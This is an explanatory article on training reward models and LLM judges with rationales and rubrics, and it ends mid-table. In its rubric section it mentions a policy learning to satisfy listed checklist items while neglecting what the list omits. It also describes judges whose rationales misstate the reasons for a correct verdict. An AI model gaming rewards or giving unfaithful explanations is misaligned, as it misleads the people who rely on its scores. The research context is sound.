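# Using rationales and rubrics to train reward models that predict human preferences

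## Preference labels, reward models and the reasons behind a choice

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of several responses to a prompt people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores responses from the language model being trained, known as the policy, and an optimizer adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several finished responses. Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the preferred one.

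A preference label does not include the reason for the choice. In recent years, researchers have tried to supply reasons with language models, either as a rationale, which is free text explaining a choice, or as a rubric, which is an explicit list of criteria for judging responses. Whether such reasons make predictions of human preferences more accurate, and which of the two forms works better, are empirical questions.

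### From a label to a score

A scalar reward model outputs one number per response and no text. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert explains that such a model is usually built by adding a linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the language model's internal state at the last token of the response into that number.

Training needs a link between those numbers and the labels. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network outputs numbers of either sign, so one writes p as exp(r) and lets the network produce r:

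P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person prefers A. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change this probability, so the scores order the responses to one prompt but have no absolute scale.

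Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, which amounts to minimizing this loss over all pairs:

Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the label marks A, the loss on our pair is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it marks B, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and the update lowers A's score and raises B's. This is ordinary two-way classification. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that both responses may be wrong, and the label only marks the better of the two.

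### One pair, several explanations

In an invented example, someone cooking pasta at 2,500 metres asks whether to change the cooking time. Response A reads, "Yes, give it a few extra minutes. At that height water boils at about 92 °C, so pasta cooks more slowly." Response B reads, "What a gorgeous place to be making dinner! You're so smart to check, because altitude really does matter. Water boils at a higher temperature up there, so the pasta will be ready sooner than you expect. Take it off the heat two or three minutes early, and enjoy the view!" The preference label marks A as the better response.

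A could have won because it is accurate and B has the physics backwards, because it is less than half as long, or because its tone is plain and B's is gushing. The label is consistent with any of these reasons or any mix of them. A scalar reward model that rewards only brevity could give the same scores of 1.2 and 0.4, and therefore have the same loss, as one that had learned something about boiling points. Only other pairs can distinguish the two models, and large collections of pairs have their own biases. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and flattery among those that pass from preference data into models.

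*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66, a higher score than the correct sentence.

A free-form rationale for the pasta pair might run:

> Response A is better. It correctly advises a longer cooking time and gives the right reason, which is that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude. Response B has the physics backwards, and a cook who followed it would drain the pasta while it was still hard. B is friendlier, but that does not make up for wrong advice.

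A checklist, which is a rubric made of yes/no questions, could look like this:

1. Does the response tell the cook to boil the pasta for longer?
2. Does it state correctly how altitude changes the boiling point of water?
3. Does it answer in three sentences or fewer?
4. Does it do without flattery and exclamation marks?

A passes all four items and B passes none. The rationale includes a judgment about whether friendliness or accuracy matters more. The checklist has no weights unless someone adds them, so brevity counts as much as correct physics. A model that applied only items 3 and 4 would still choose A, so agreement with the label is weak evidence that the reasons were good. People can write rationales and rubrics, and some datasets include critiques by human annotators, but writing them takes far longer than clicking on a preferred response.

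### Judges that write, and how to train them

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that writes text about the responses and then gives a verdict on which is better. The simplest version is an off-the-shelf chat model with a suitable prompt. Lambert reports that prompted judges tend to trail trained reward models on the standard test sets. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys comparisons in which judges and scorers start from the same base model. In some reasoning settings the judges typically win, though they take longer to return a score. The two findings are compatible, because Lambert compares a judge that had no special training with a scorer that did. Testing whether writing helps requires holding the base model and the training data fixed.

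Developers train judges in three main ways, often in combination.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to reproduce written judgments token by token. For the pasta pair, the input would be the question with both responses, and the target would be the rationale above, followed by "A". A stronger model usually writes the target texts. It may be given the preferred response beforehand (label-conditioned generation), which almost guarantees the right verdict but can lead the model to make up reasons to fit it. Developers may instead apply a consistency filter, keeping a generated rationale or rubric only if a judge using it reaches the recorded label. Either way, the training data includes no examples of judgments to avoid.

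Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains on bad examples. Each training example contains a better and a worse judgment of the same pair, such as a rationale that ends in "A" and another that ends in "B". DPO needs no separate reward model because it computes the reward from the judge's own probabilities. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) gives this implicit reward as β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π(y) is the probability that the judge in training assigns to the text y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the model it started from, and β is a constant. The prompt term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, and minimizing that loss raises the probability of the better judgment relative to the worse one.

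Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, doesn't need judgments written in advance. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, a rule gives each a reward, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the judge writes eight judgments and six match the recorded label. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct judgment gets a value of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about +0.58, and each wrong one gets about −1.73. If all eight are correct, every value is zero and the pair provides no training signal. Rewarding only the correct verdict is called outcome-only training. Under it, a judgment that favors A for its short sentences gets the same reward as one that favors A for its physics.

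### Three uses of a rubric

Rubrics enter this machinery at different points, and papers with "rubric" in the title can be about quite different things.

A rubric can be a training target or an input to the judge. In the first case, the model learns to write criteria, often at the start of its own judgment, so it would write the four pasta questions before giving its verdict. In the second, a person or a rubric generator (a model that writes rubrics for a judge to apply) supplies the four questions, and the judge reads them along with the two responses. Researchers can then measure what the criteria contribute by changing the rubric while keeping the judge the same. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that a generated rubric can omit an important requirement or include irrelevant ones, and that the final reward can then mislead even when the judge's text is fluent.

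The remaining use of rubrics is to reward a policy directly, without a learned preference predictor. A response gets a higher reward the more rubric items it satisfies. Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, a method from 2025, extracts a checklist from each instruction and turns a response's scores on the items into the reward. Because such a setup has no preferred response to predict, it cannot show whether criteria help predict preferences. The policy can also learn to satisfy the listed items and neglect whatever the list leaves out.

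### What the test sets measure

Researchers usually evaluate reward models and judges by preference accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the verdict matches the recorded label. The meaning of this measure depends on where the labels came from.

Early tests of reward models used held-out human choices from RLHF projects. According to Lambert and colleagues, annotators disagree so often that accuracy on those sets has a ceiling between 60 and 70%. For RewardBench, they used pairs of responses with a checkable difference. Of its 2,985 pairs, 1,431 compare correct code or mathematics with faulty versions, and 740 depend on whether a model should refuse a request. The rest are pairs of chat responses, including some trick cases in which the rejected response looks polished but answers a different question.

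*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by setting one chosen response against three rejected ones, mostly on user prompts that had not appeared in earlier tests. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. The labelling method varies by domain. Small programs check whether a response followed a precise instruction, two language models must agree on whether a response is factually accurate, and mathematics labels come from majority voting followed by a manual check. One domain, Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers and has its own scoring rule. RewardBench 2 scores are not always comparable, because some are based on only part of the benchmark. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop its method and the other 1,263 to test it.

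RM-Bench tests whether reward models confuse style with substance, as in the pasta pair. Liu and colleagues wrote each correct and each incorrect response in three styles (short, long, and long with formatting) and compared every correct version with every incorrect one. "Hard" accuracy is accuracy on the comparisons in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. A leading scalar model of 2024 scored 46.6% on these, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

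*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collects 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, that a single model gave to the same difficult question. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts contradict each other, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%. Order makes no difference to a scalar reward model, so its chance level stays at 50%, and comparing raw scores between the two kinds of judge requires some care.

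The remaining two sets get their labels from very different sources. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to score responses across 49 scenarios and built more than 18,000 pairs from the scores. In a sample, human annotators agreed with the resulting labels on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE; Frick, Li and colleagues) uses 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and a separate set of responses with verified correctness.

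| Test set | Contents | Chance level | Source of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs: chat, safety, reasoning | 50% | Mostly known errors and refusals, with human verification |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts in six domains, most with four responses | 25%, except Ties | Programs, language models and manual checks, by domain |
| RM-Bench | About 1,300 prompts, three correct and three incorrect responses each | 50% | Unit tests, reference answers, human fact checks, refusals |
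| RMB | Over 18,000 pairs, plus lists with one winner and several losers | 50% on pairs, a third or less on lists | GPT-4 scores |
| PPE | 16,038 human votes; 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | 50% on pairs | Users' choices; verified correctness |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding | 25% for judges, who see both orders | Verified correctness |

Only the voting half of PPE consists entirely of ordinary users' choices. Response length predicts a good deal of these votes but almost nothing about which response is correct. On the voting half's hard prompts, the best entry, an ensemble of prompted judges, scored 68.6%. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably looks only at length, scored 59.8%, ahead of a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The same baseline averaged 46% on the correctness half.

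It is less clear how much this matters for ranking models. Malik and colleagues trained 17 reward models and found a correlation of 0.89 between their scores on RewardBench 2 and on PPE's human votes. But these were all scalar models trained with a common recipe, and they varied widely in quality. Among top reward models, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and results after RLHF. A gain of two or three points on a correctness test is therefore weak evidence about people's preferences.

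Training data have the same problem. UltraFeedback, a widely used training set, consists of ratings by GPT-4. According to Lambert, its pairs match the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. Zhou and colleagues cite UltraFeedback as a precedent for the scoring in RMB. A judge trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RMB can do well by predicting how models of the GPT-4 family rate text, whether or not people would agree.

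## Con-J: free-form rationales sorted by the preference label

Early trained judges mostly imitated a stronger model. The openly available judges Auto-J and Prometheus 2, for example, learned by supervised fine-tuning on judgments written by GPT-4. In 2024, several groups trained judges without a stronger model. They had a language model write its own judgments of labelled pairs and used the preference labels to sort the good judgments from the bad. From 2025 on, researchers moved largely to reinforcement learning and to judges that write or receive explicit criteria.

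Con-J, short for "contrastive judgments", is the most thoroughly tested of the 2024 methods. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares it with scalar reward models trained on the same pairs and with a version of Con-J that writes no rationale.

### Sampling and sorting

Con-J starts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter chat model. The prompt contains the question, both responses, and an instruction to write a rationale followed by a verdict, which is the number of the better response. The model generates eight judgments by random sampling. A judgment counts as positive if its verdict matches the preference label, and as negative if the verdict is wrong or missing. Verdicts are missing when judgments are cut off at the 512-token limit. Ye and colleagues kept these unfinished judgments as negatives because the judge's outputs otherwise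 kept getting longer during training.

Each training example combines a positive and a negative judgment of the same pair. Suppose that six of the eight judgments of the pasta pair choose A, one chooses B and one breaks off without a verdict. The six are positive and the other two are negative. A positive judgment might point out that B has the physics backwards, while a negative one might prefer B because it is friendlier and gives a specific number of minutes. If each judgment is used only once, the pasta pair yields two training examples. The paper is ambiguous about whether judgments can be reused. Its pseudocode combines every positive judgment with every negative one, which would give twelve examples here, but its text gives a maximum of four examples from eight judgments.

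Often all eight verdicts agree, which leaves no opposing judgments to contrast. Ye and colleagues therefore added hint-driven sampling, in which the prompt states that one response is better and asks for the rationale. One hint names the preferred response and another the rejected one, so the model generates rationales conditioned on both the true label and a false one, and every preference pair yields at least one training example. The pseudocode, which also appears in the first version of the paper, *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds this hinted example for every pair, even when ordinary sampling has already produced both kinds of judgment.

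### The loss on the pasta pair

Con-J then trains on these examples with DPO and a small supervised term:

Loss = −log σ(η log[π(j⁺) / π₀(j⁺)] − η log[π(j⁻) / π₀(j⁻)]) − α log π(j⁺)

Here j⁺ and j⁻ are the positive and negative judgments, π is the judge being trained, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and η is a constant. All probabilities are conditional on the prompt, which contains the question and both responses.

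At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the first term is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose after some updates the log-probability of the positive pasta judgment has risen by 2 and that of the negative one has fallen by 3. If η is 0.1, the difference inside σ is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the first term falls to about 0.47.

The first term depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would be the same if the log-probability of the positive judgment had fallen by 1 and that of the negative one by 6. The supervised term counteracts such a decline in the positive judgment. Its weight α is 0.000001, so a positive judgment with a log-probability of −60 adds 0.00006 to the loss. Ye and colleagues kept the weight this small because all positive judgments share a fixed template, and a stronger term would quickly inflate the template's probability.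 Leaving the term out made little difference on creative writing and code but reduced accuracy on mathematics.

Ye and colleagues use negative judgments because a model that only imitates correct ones may mainly learn the wording they share. They argue that "answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is the right judgment for some pairs, while "answer 2 has logical errors, so answer 1 is better" is right for others. Training on a right and a wrong judgment of the same pair pushes the model to learn the difference between them.

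### Accuracy on the same pairs

The main comparison used three commercial datasets with human labels: about 120,000 pairs for creative writing, 50,000 for mathematics and 50,000 for code. One annotator labelled each pair and another verified the label. Con-J and the two scalar models started from the same base model. One scalar model scored each response separately, and the other took both as input together.

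| Preference accuracy (%) | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Untrained base model as judge | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Scalar model, separate responses | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Scalar model, both responses | 69.2 | 84.6 | 69.6 |
| Con-J, positive judgments only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
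| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Con-J's lead over the scalar models is statistically significant only for creative writing, where it is three points. Ye and colleagues described the two approaches as comparable in 2024, but in 2025, with the same figures, they wrote that Con-J outperforms the scalar model.

The rationales probably didn't produce even this lead. Ye and colleagues also trained a version of Con-J that outputs only the verdict, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The lead may instead come from the training method or the output format. Con-J generates text as its base model does, while a scalar model has to learn a new output layer from scratch. Ye and colleagues suggest that rationales didn't improve accuracy because the responses often already contain the necessary reasoning, so a judge can follow the steps of a worked solution without writing its own. This is plausible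 for mathematics, but less so for poems and headlines.

The hints helped much more, adding 11 points on creative writing. However, the version without hints also had fewer usable training pairs, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the hints themselves and how much from the extra data.

### Training on biased data

Rationales did help when Ye and colleagues deliberately biased the training data. They used pairs of mathematics solutions in which the preferred one was correct and the rejected one wrong. To create a verbosity bias, they had GPT-4o restate the preferred solution and appended the restatement, which added length but no information. To create a format bias, they had GPT-4o rewrite the preferred solution in everyday language and the rejected one in formal mathematical language. They varied the share of altered training pairs from none to all. An adversarial test set reversed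 the pattern, for instance by making the wrong solutions longer.

Con-J was less affected by the biased data than the scalar model. On the adversarial tests, it also beat the version without rationales once the format bias affected more than 20% of training pairs, or the verbosity bias more than 33%. On the unaltered test set, the two versions had similar averages but differed on pairs whose preferred solution was the shorter one. With the verbosity bias in every training pair, Con-J was right on 58.71% of these pairs and the version without rationales on 47.14%. So rationales weakened the bias but came nowhere near removing it, since 58.71% is a poor result on problems with a checkable answer.

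Some of this robustness came from the base model. After training with the format bias in a third of the pairs, Con-J did better than the scalar model in some cases and worse in others. The untrained base model was correct in 85.6% of the cases where Con-J did better, but in only 49.8% of those where Con-J did worse. Ye and colleagues note that this could become a problem when people want to train a judge on values that differ from the base model's. Resisting the labels was right in this experiment because the altered features were irrelevant to correctness. But Chatbot Arena votes partly follow length, so a judge that ignores length might predict them less accurately.

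### Self-Taught Evaluators: repeated rounds without human labels

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) uses no human preference labels. Researchers at Meta selected 20,582 reasoning questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had Mixtral, an open model, answer them. Mixtral then wrote a related but different question for each, together with a good answer to it. This answer became the rejected response to the original question. For the pasta question, the altered question could be how long to boil an egg at 2,500 metres, and a good answer to that would be of little use to someone cooking pasta.

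The judge then wrote 15 judgments of each pair, with Mixtral as the judge in the first round. Wang and colleagues used rejection sampling: they discarded every judgment with the wrong verdict and kept one of the others at random. If no judgment was right, they dropped the pair. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the remaining judgments, starting from the original model each round, and the resulting model was the judge in the next round. A better judge should reach correct verdicts on harder pairs, which then enter the training set.

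| Round | RewardBench | Gain | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Accuracy on HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 75.4 | – | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | +8.5 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 86.0 | +2.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 87.5 | +1.5 | 78.9 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 87.7 | +0.2 | 77.5 | 71.4 |
| 5 | 88.3 | +0.6 | 78.9 | 71.0 |

About two thirds of the gain on RewardBench came in the first round. The gains from the last two rounds are hard to tell apart from noise, since reshuffling the order of the responses was enough to move the final judge's score between 88.3 and 88.9. The score fell to 85.5 when the better response always came first and rose to 91.1 when it always came last.

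The scores in the other two columns, which are based on human labels, rose much less. Agreement on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, rose by about one point in the first round and then stayed flat. Accuracy on HelpSteer2, whose labels come from human ratings, rose by 5.5 points. The constructed pairs taught the judge to notice when a response answers the wrong question. RewardBench includes trick cases like this in its hard chat category, where the score rose the most, from 58.9 to 84.2.

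Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure on HelpSteer2's human-labelled training pairs and reached 87.0 on RewardBench, slightly lower than with the synthetic data. They cite a scalar reward model of the same size, also built on Llama 3 and trained on HelpSteer2, which scored 88.8. They did not train a version of their judge that gives only verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the written reasoning improved accuracy.

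Imitating correct judgments worked well here, but it added less than two points in Con-J's ablation. The Llama model is ten times larger than Con-J's, and the training pairs and tests also differ, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that a judge needs negative examples.

### Rationales as an extra target for the policy

*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses rationales to train a policy rather than a separate reward model. Its method, RDPO, starts from an ordinary preference dataset and has a language model explain why the preferred response was chosen, so the rationales are again conditioned on the label.

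The probability of observing both the preference and the rationale r is the probability of the preference times the probability of the rationale given that preference. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

Loss = −log σ(β log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B) / π_ref(B)]) − γ log π(r | A preferred to B)

All probabilities are also conditional on the user's prompt. The first term is DPO on the responses themselves, whereas Con-J applied DPO to judgments about them. In the pasta example, the first term makes the policy more likely to write response A and less likely to write response B. The second term trains the same policy to write the rationale when the prompt contains both responses and names A as the winner. The factor γ weights this second term, and Just and colleagues set it to 2 in their main experiments. After training, the policy doesn't need to write a rationale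 when it answers questions.

In the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 wrote the rationales and was also the policy. Just and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of a supervised fine-tuned model. On the Orca preference dataset, plain DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% with 9,000 pairs. RDPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and eventually exceeded 66%.

Some of this gain may come from shorter answers. GPT-4o judged which response was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", and RDPO's answers on Orca were less than a fifth as long as DPO's. But Just and colleagues also found that RDPO had an advantage on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, after adjusting for length.

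They compared general and detailed rationales. A general rationale for the pasta pair would be that A is accurate and direct, while B contains an error and unnecessary praise. A detailed one would include the boiling point and the advice to drain the pasta early. On Orca, general rationales raised the win rate with fewer pairs than detailed ones, perhaps because qualities such as clarity and directness recur across many prompts. Models trained on 3,000 pairs with either kind of rationale beat a DPO model trained on 11,000 pairs, with win rates above 57%.

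Whether detailed or general rationales worked better depended on the model. Just and colleagues tried six values of γ and measured win rates against DPO. For Mistral-7B-v0.1, detailed rationales won 60 to 66% of the time and general ones 60 to 63%. For Zephyr-7B-Beta, general rationales won 55 to 58% of the time, but detailed ones won only 48 to 51%, no improvement over DPO.

The content of the rationales mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled the detailed rationales so that each was attached to a different pair, the resulting policy lost 99% of comparisons with one trained on the originals. When they reversed the meaning of the general rationales, the policy lost 87% of comparisons.

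Just and colleagues also derive a bound on generalization error, which implies that rationales reduce the amount of data needed if they are informative about the preference and contain little else. The bound applies to a model that reads a rationale and then predicts the preference. In RDPO, the policy instead learns to write a rationale for a preference it already knows, so the bound only weakly supports the method. The win rates measure the quality of a policy's answers rather than how accurately a model predicts preferences.

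### Correct verdicts with poor reasons

Con-J and Self-Taught Evaluators both sort judgments by the verdict alone. A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so half of its judgments pass regardless of their reasons. Even if a judge picks the right response only one time in ten, rejection sampling with 15 attempts per pair would find at least one correct verdict, and so a training example, for about 79% of such pairs (1 − 0.9¹⁵). In Con-J, the hint also tells the judge which verdict to give.

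Sorting by verdict can also penalize good reasoning. In Con-J, a judgment that explains the pasta physics correctly but names the wrong response would count as a negative example, and DPO would make that reasoning less likely.

Ye and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that a correct judgment need not rest on a correct rationale. They give a real example in which soldiers have to build a 2,000-metre line and have averaged 350 metres a day for three days. The problem is to find how much they must build on each of the remaining two days. The first answer wrongly calculates 2,000 − 350 × 3 as 1,400 and arrives at 700 metres, while the second correctly gives 475. Con-J chose the second answer, but its rationale called the first one accurate and did not mention the arithmetic error.

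Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate rationales from six versions of the mathematics judge. As the number of training examples grew from 2,000 to 64,000, the rationales became more correct but less consistent with the verdicts. Ratings by six graduate students showed the same pattern, though the drop in consistency was tiny. Average correctness rose from 2.95 out of 5 for the untrained model to 3.47 for Con-J, while consistency fell from 2.91 to 2.87 out of 3. The researchers suspect that the labels improve the verdicts faster than the reasoning because they supervise only the verdicts.

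Poor consistency is at least a useful sign that the verdict may be wrong. When GPT-4o rated a rationale as unclear or at odds with the verdict, the verdict was right only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. Ye and colleagues also found that controlling the quality of the rationales made the verdicts more accurate. Later researchers have measured how often correct verdicts rest on poor reasons.

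## RationalRewards: rationales for image preferences written with the label in view

Con-J used hints about the label for some of its training rationales. RationalRewards, an April 2026 reward model for generated and edited images, uses the label to generate all of its rationales. A large vision-language model is given two images and people's recorded preference between them, and explains that preference. A smaller model then learns to write such explanations without the label. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedure PARROT, for Preference-Anchored Rationalization.

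### Explaining a known preference

In an invented example, someone uploads a photograph of a café and asks for the window sign to read OPEN. Edit A spells the word correctly but turns the green awning slightly blue. Edit B leaves the awning unchanged but misspells the word as OPNE. The label marks A as preferred.

The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, receives the photograph, the request, both edits and a line stating the human preference. Its prompt lists four aspects to judge: whether the edit follows the request, whether it preserves the rest of the photograph, whether it looks physically plausible, and whether any lettering is correct. For each aspect, the teacher writes a justification, scores both edits from 1 to 4 and names a winner. It then writes a summary. In our example, it might score B higher for preserving the photograph and A higher for the lettering. The four aspects are in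 effect a rubric shared by all pairs, so the teacher writes free-form rationales but has to organize them under fixed headings.

The rationales then go through a consistency filter. The teacher rereads each rationale without the label and predicts whether A is preferred, B is preferred or they tie. About 72% of the predictions match the label, and discarding the other rationales reduces roughly 80,000 pairs to 57,600.

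The filter can catch a rationale that supports the wrong image or doesn't clearly support either, but it can't catch a false reason for the right verdict. The prompt that Wang and colleagues print for this step contains only the request and the rationale, not the images. If the teacher had falsely claimed that edit B bent the door frame, the rationale would still point to A and pass. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that the filter removes hallucinations, such as praise for a sunset that isn't in the image.

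Finally, a student model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, learns by supervised fine-tuning to write the surviving rationales from the images and the request alone. It also learns to assess single images, because training an image generator requires a score for each image. To create the training examples for this task, the teacher assesses one image at a time with the pairwise rationale as a reference. Its prompt includes instructions not to mention the reference and to write as if the judgment were its own.

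### The probabilistic argument

Wang and colleagues derive PARROT from a standard method for models with an unobserved variable, which here is the rationale. Let x be the request and images, y the preference and z a rationale. A judge that writes before it decides can reach the verdict y through many different rationales, so its total probability of y is a sum over all of them:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

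Nobody can add up every possible text. The usual solution is to choose a distribution q(z | x, y) that proposes likely rationales, and to work with a lower bound on the logarithm of the sum:

log P(y | x) ≥ E_q[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The first term is high when the proposed rationales lead to the recorded preference. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the proposed rationales differ from those the judge would write without the label.

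Suppose the student can write only two rationales about the café, one on the spelling and one on the awning. It writes the first with probability 0.4 and then picks A 90% of the time. It writes the second with probability 0.6 and then picks A 20% of the time. Its total probability of picking A is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. A teacher who knows that A won always writes about the spelling. The first term of the bound is then log 0.9, or −0.11, and the divergence is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. The bound is −1.02, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36, the spelling rationale's share of the 0.48. If training raises the student's probability of writing about the spelling to 0.8, the bound rises to the log of 0.72 and the true probability of picking A rises to 0.76.

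Each step of PARROT corresponds to part of this formula. The label-conditioned teacher supplies q, the filter is meant to raise the first term, and fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text reduces the divergence. The filter corresponds only loosely, because it uses the teacher's predictions without the images, while the first term concerns the student's predictions from the images and the rationale.

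The bound also gives no reason to prefer an explanation to a bare restatement of the label. Suppose the teacher's whole rationale were "A is better". The first term would be zero, because the verdict follows with certainty, and the divergence would be the negative log of the student's probability of writing "A is better". The bound would then equal the student's log-probability of the right verdict, which a judge trained without rationales also learns to maximize. If explanations are better training targets than bare verdicts, the reason must be how neural networks learn, which the derivation doesn't cover.

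### Anchored rationales against plain distillation

For the main ablation, Wang and colleagues trained the same 8B model on the same amount of data from the same teacher, but without anchoring the rationales to the preference labels. They tested the models on Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), GenAI-Bench and EditReward-Bench, which contain pairs of generated or edited images.

| Preference accuracy (%) | MMRB2, text to image | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, text to image | GenAI-Bench, editing |
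| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained 8B model | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| 8B, plain distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| 8B, RationalRewards | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| 32B teacher, prompted | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |

Plain distillation scored lower on every test, by 6.8 points on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs and by 17.3 on GenAI-Bench editing. Most of these gaps are too large to be noise, although the gap on EditReward-Bench is less certain because that test has only 133 pairs.

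Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from structured rationalization rather than access to a larger teacher. The ablation rules out the teacher's knowledge as the whole explanation, but it changes several things at once. Without the labels, the teacher presumably explained its own verdicts, which are wrong on 24 to 36% of pairs in these tests. The plain student would then have learned from many wrong verdicts, while RationalRewards learned from human verdicts. This difference in labels could account for much of the gap, whatever the rationales contain. It would also explain how the 8B student beat its teacher on four of the five tests and tied it on the fifth.

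The filter is another possible cause, since it removes vague rationales as well as wrong ones. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the plain student had a filter, the same four headings or the single-image examples. Two further experiments would help separate the causes. In one, the teacher would judge without seeing the label and PARROT would discard the teacher's wrong verdicts, as in Self-Taught Evaluators. In the other, the student would learn only the human verdicts. Ye and colleagues ran an experiment like the second for Con-J and found no significant difference in accuracy.

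The closest available comparison is with EditReward, a scalar model trained on 200,000 editing pairs. RationalRewards used 30,000 pairs from the same dataset, and a version built on the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat EditReward by 1 to 10 points on three tests. But RationalRewards also gained knowledge from its 32B teacher through the rationales, and Wang and colleagues say this knowledge is part of the reason it needed less data.

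The written critiques can also be used to improve images, which preference accuracy doesn't measure. When any aspect of an image scores below 3, RationalRewards rewrites the user's request to address the flaw, and the generator tries again. A scalar reward model, which only scores images, couldn't write the new request. One round of rewriting raised the editing model Flux.1 Kontext's score on ImgEdit-Bench from 3.52 to 4.01, compared with 3.84 after reinforcement learning on RationalRewards' scores. On a test of physically realistic editing, the method scored 48.1, while a tool that rewrites requests without seeing the first result scored 45.3.

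### The leakage objection

A teacher given the label can write a rationale that merely restates it, or give reasons that fit the label but that nobody would have found decisive without it. If the label had marked edit B, the teacher could have called the spelling a small slip and criticized A for changing the color of the awning. Both rationales are accurate about the images, but the label determines what each one emphasizes.

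The student has to choose what to emphasize without seeing the label. Once it has written two sentences about the spelling, the verdict is almost settled, so the difficult part of the judgment happens as it writes the opening of the rationale. The student may learn from the images which flaws people usually mind, but it may also learn to write fluent arguments for whichever side it starts on.

The worry predates language-model judges. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) studied explanations that crowdworkers had written for the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. When people saw the rationale and the answer options but not the question, they still picked the correct answer 43% of the time for the CoS-E dataset and 78% for ECQA. One CoS-E rationale, for a question about where to find a cheap book, was "discount shop retail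 shop". Of 1,221 CoS-E rationales, 45% gave away the answer without adding any background knowledge. Only 59 (about 5%) added knowledge without giving away the answer, such as the remark that air can't stay in an object with a hole in it.

Sun and colleagues then gave rationales to T5, a small language model, along with the questions. The first model below trained on questions alone, and the second had rationales for 5% of its training questions. Both received rationales at test time.

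| Type of CoS-E rationale at test time | Trained without rationales (%) | Trained with 5% rationales (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
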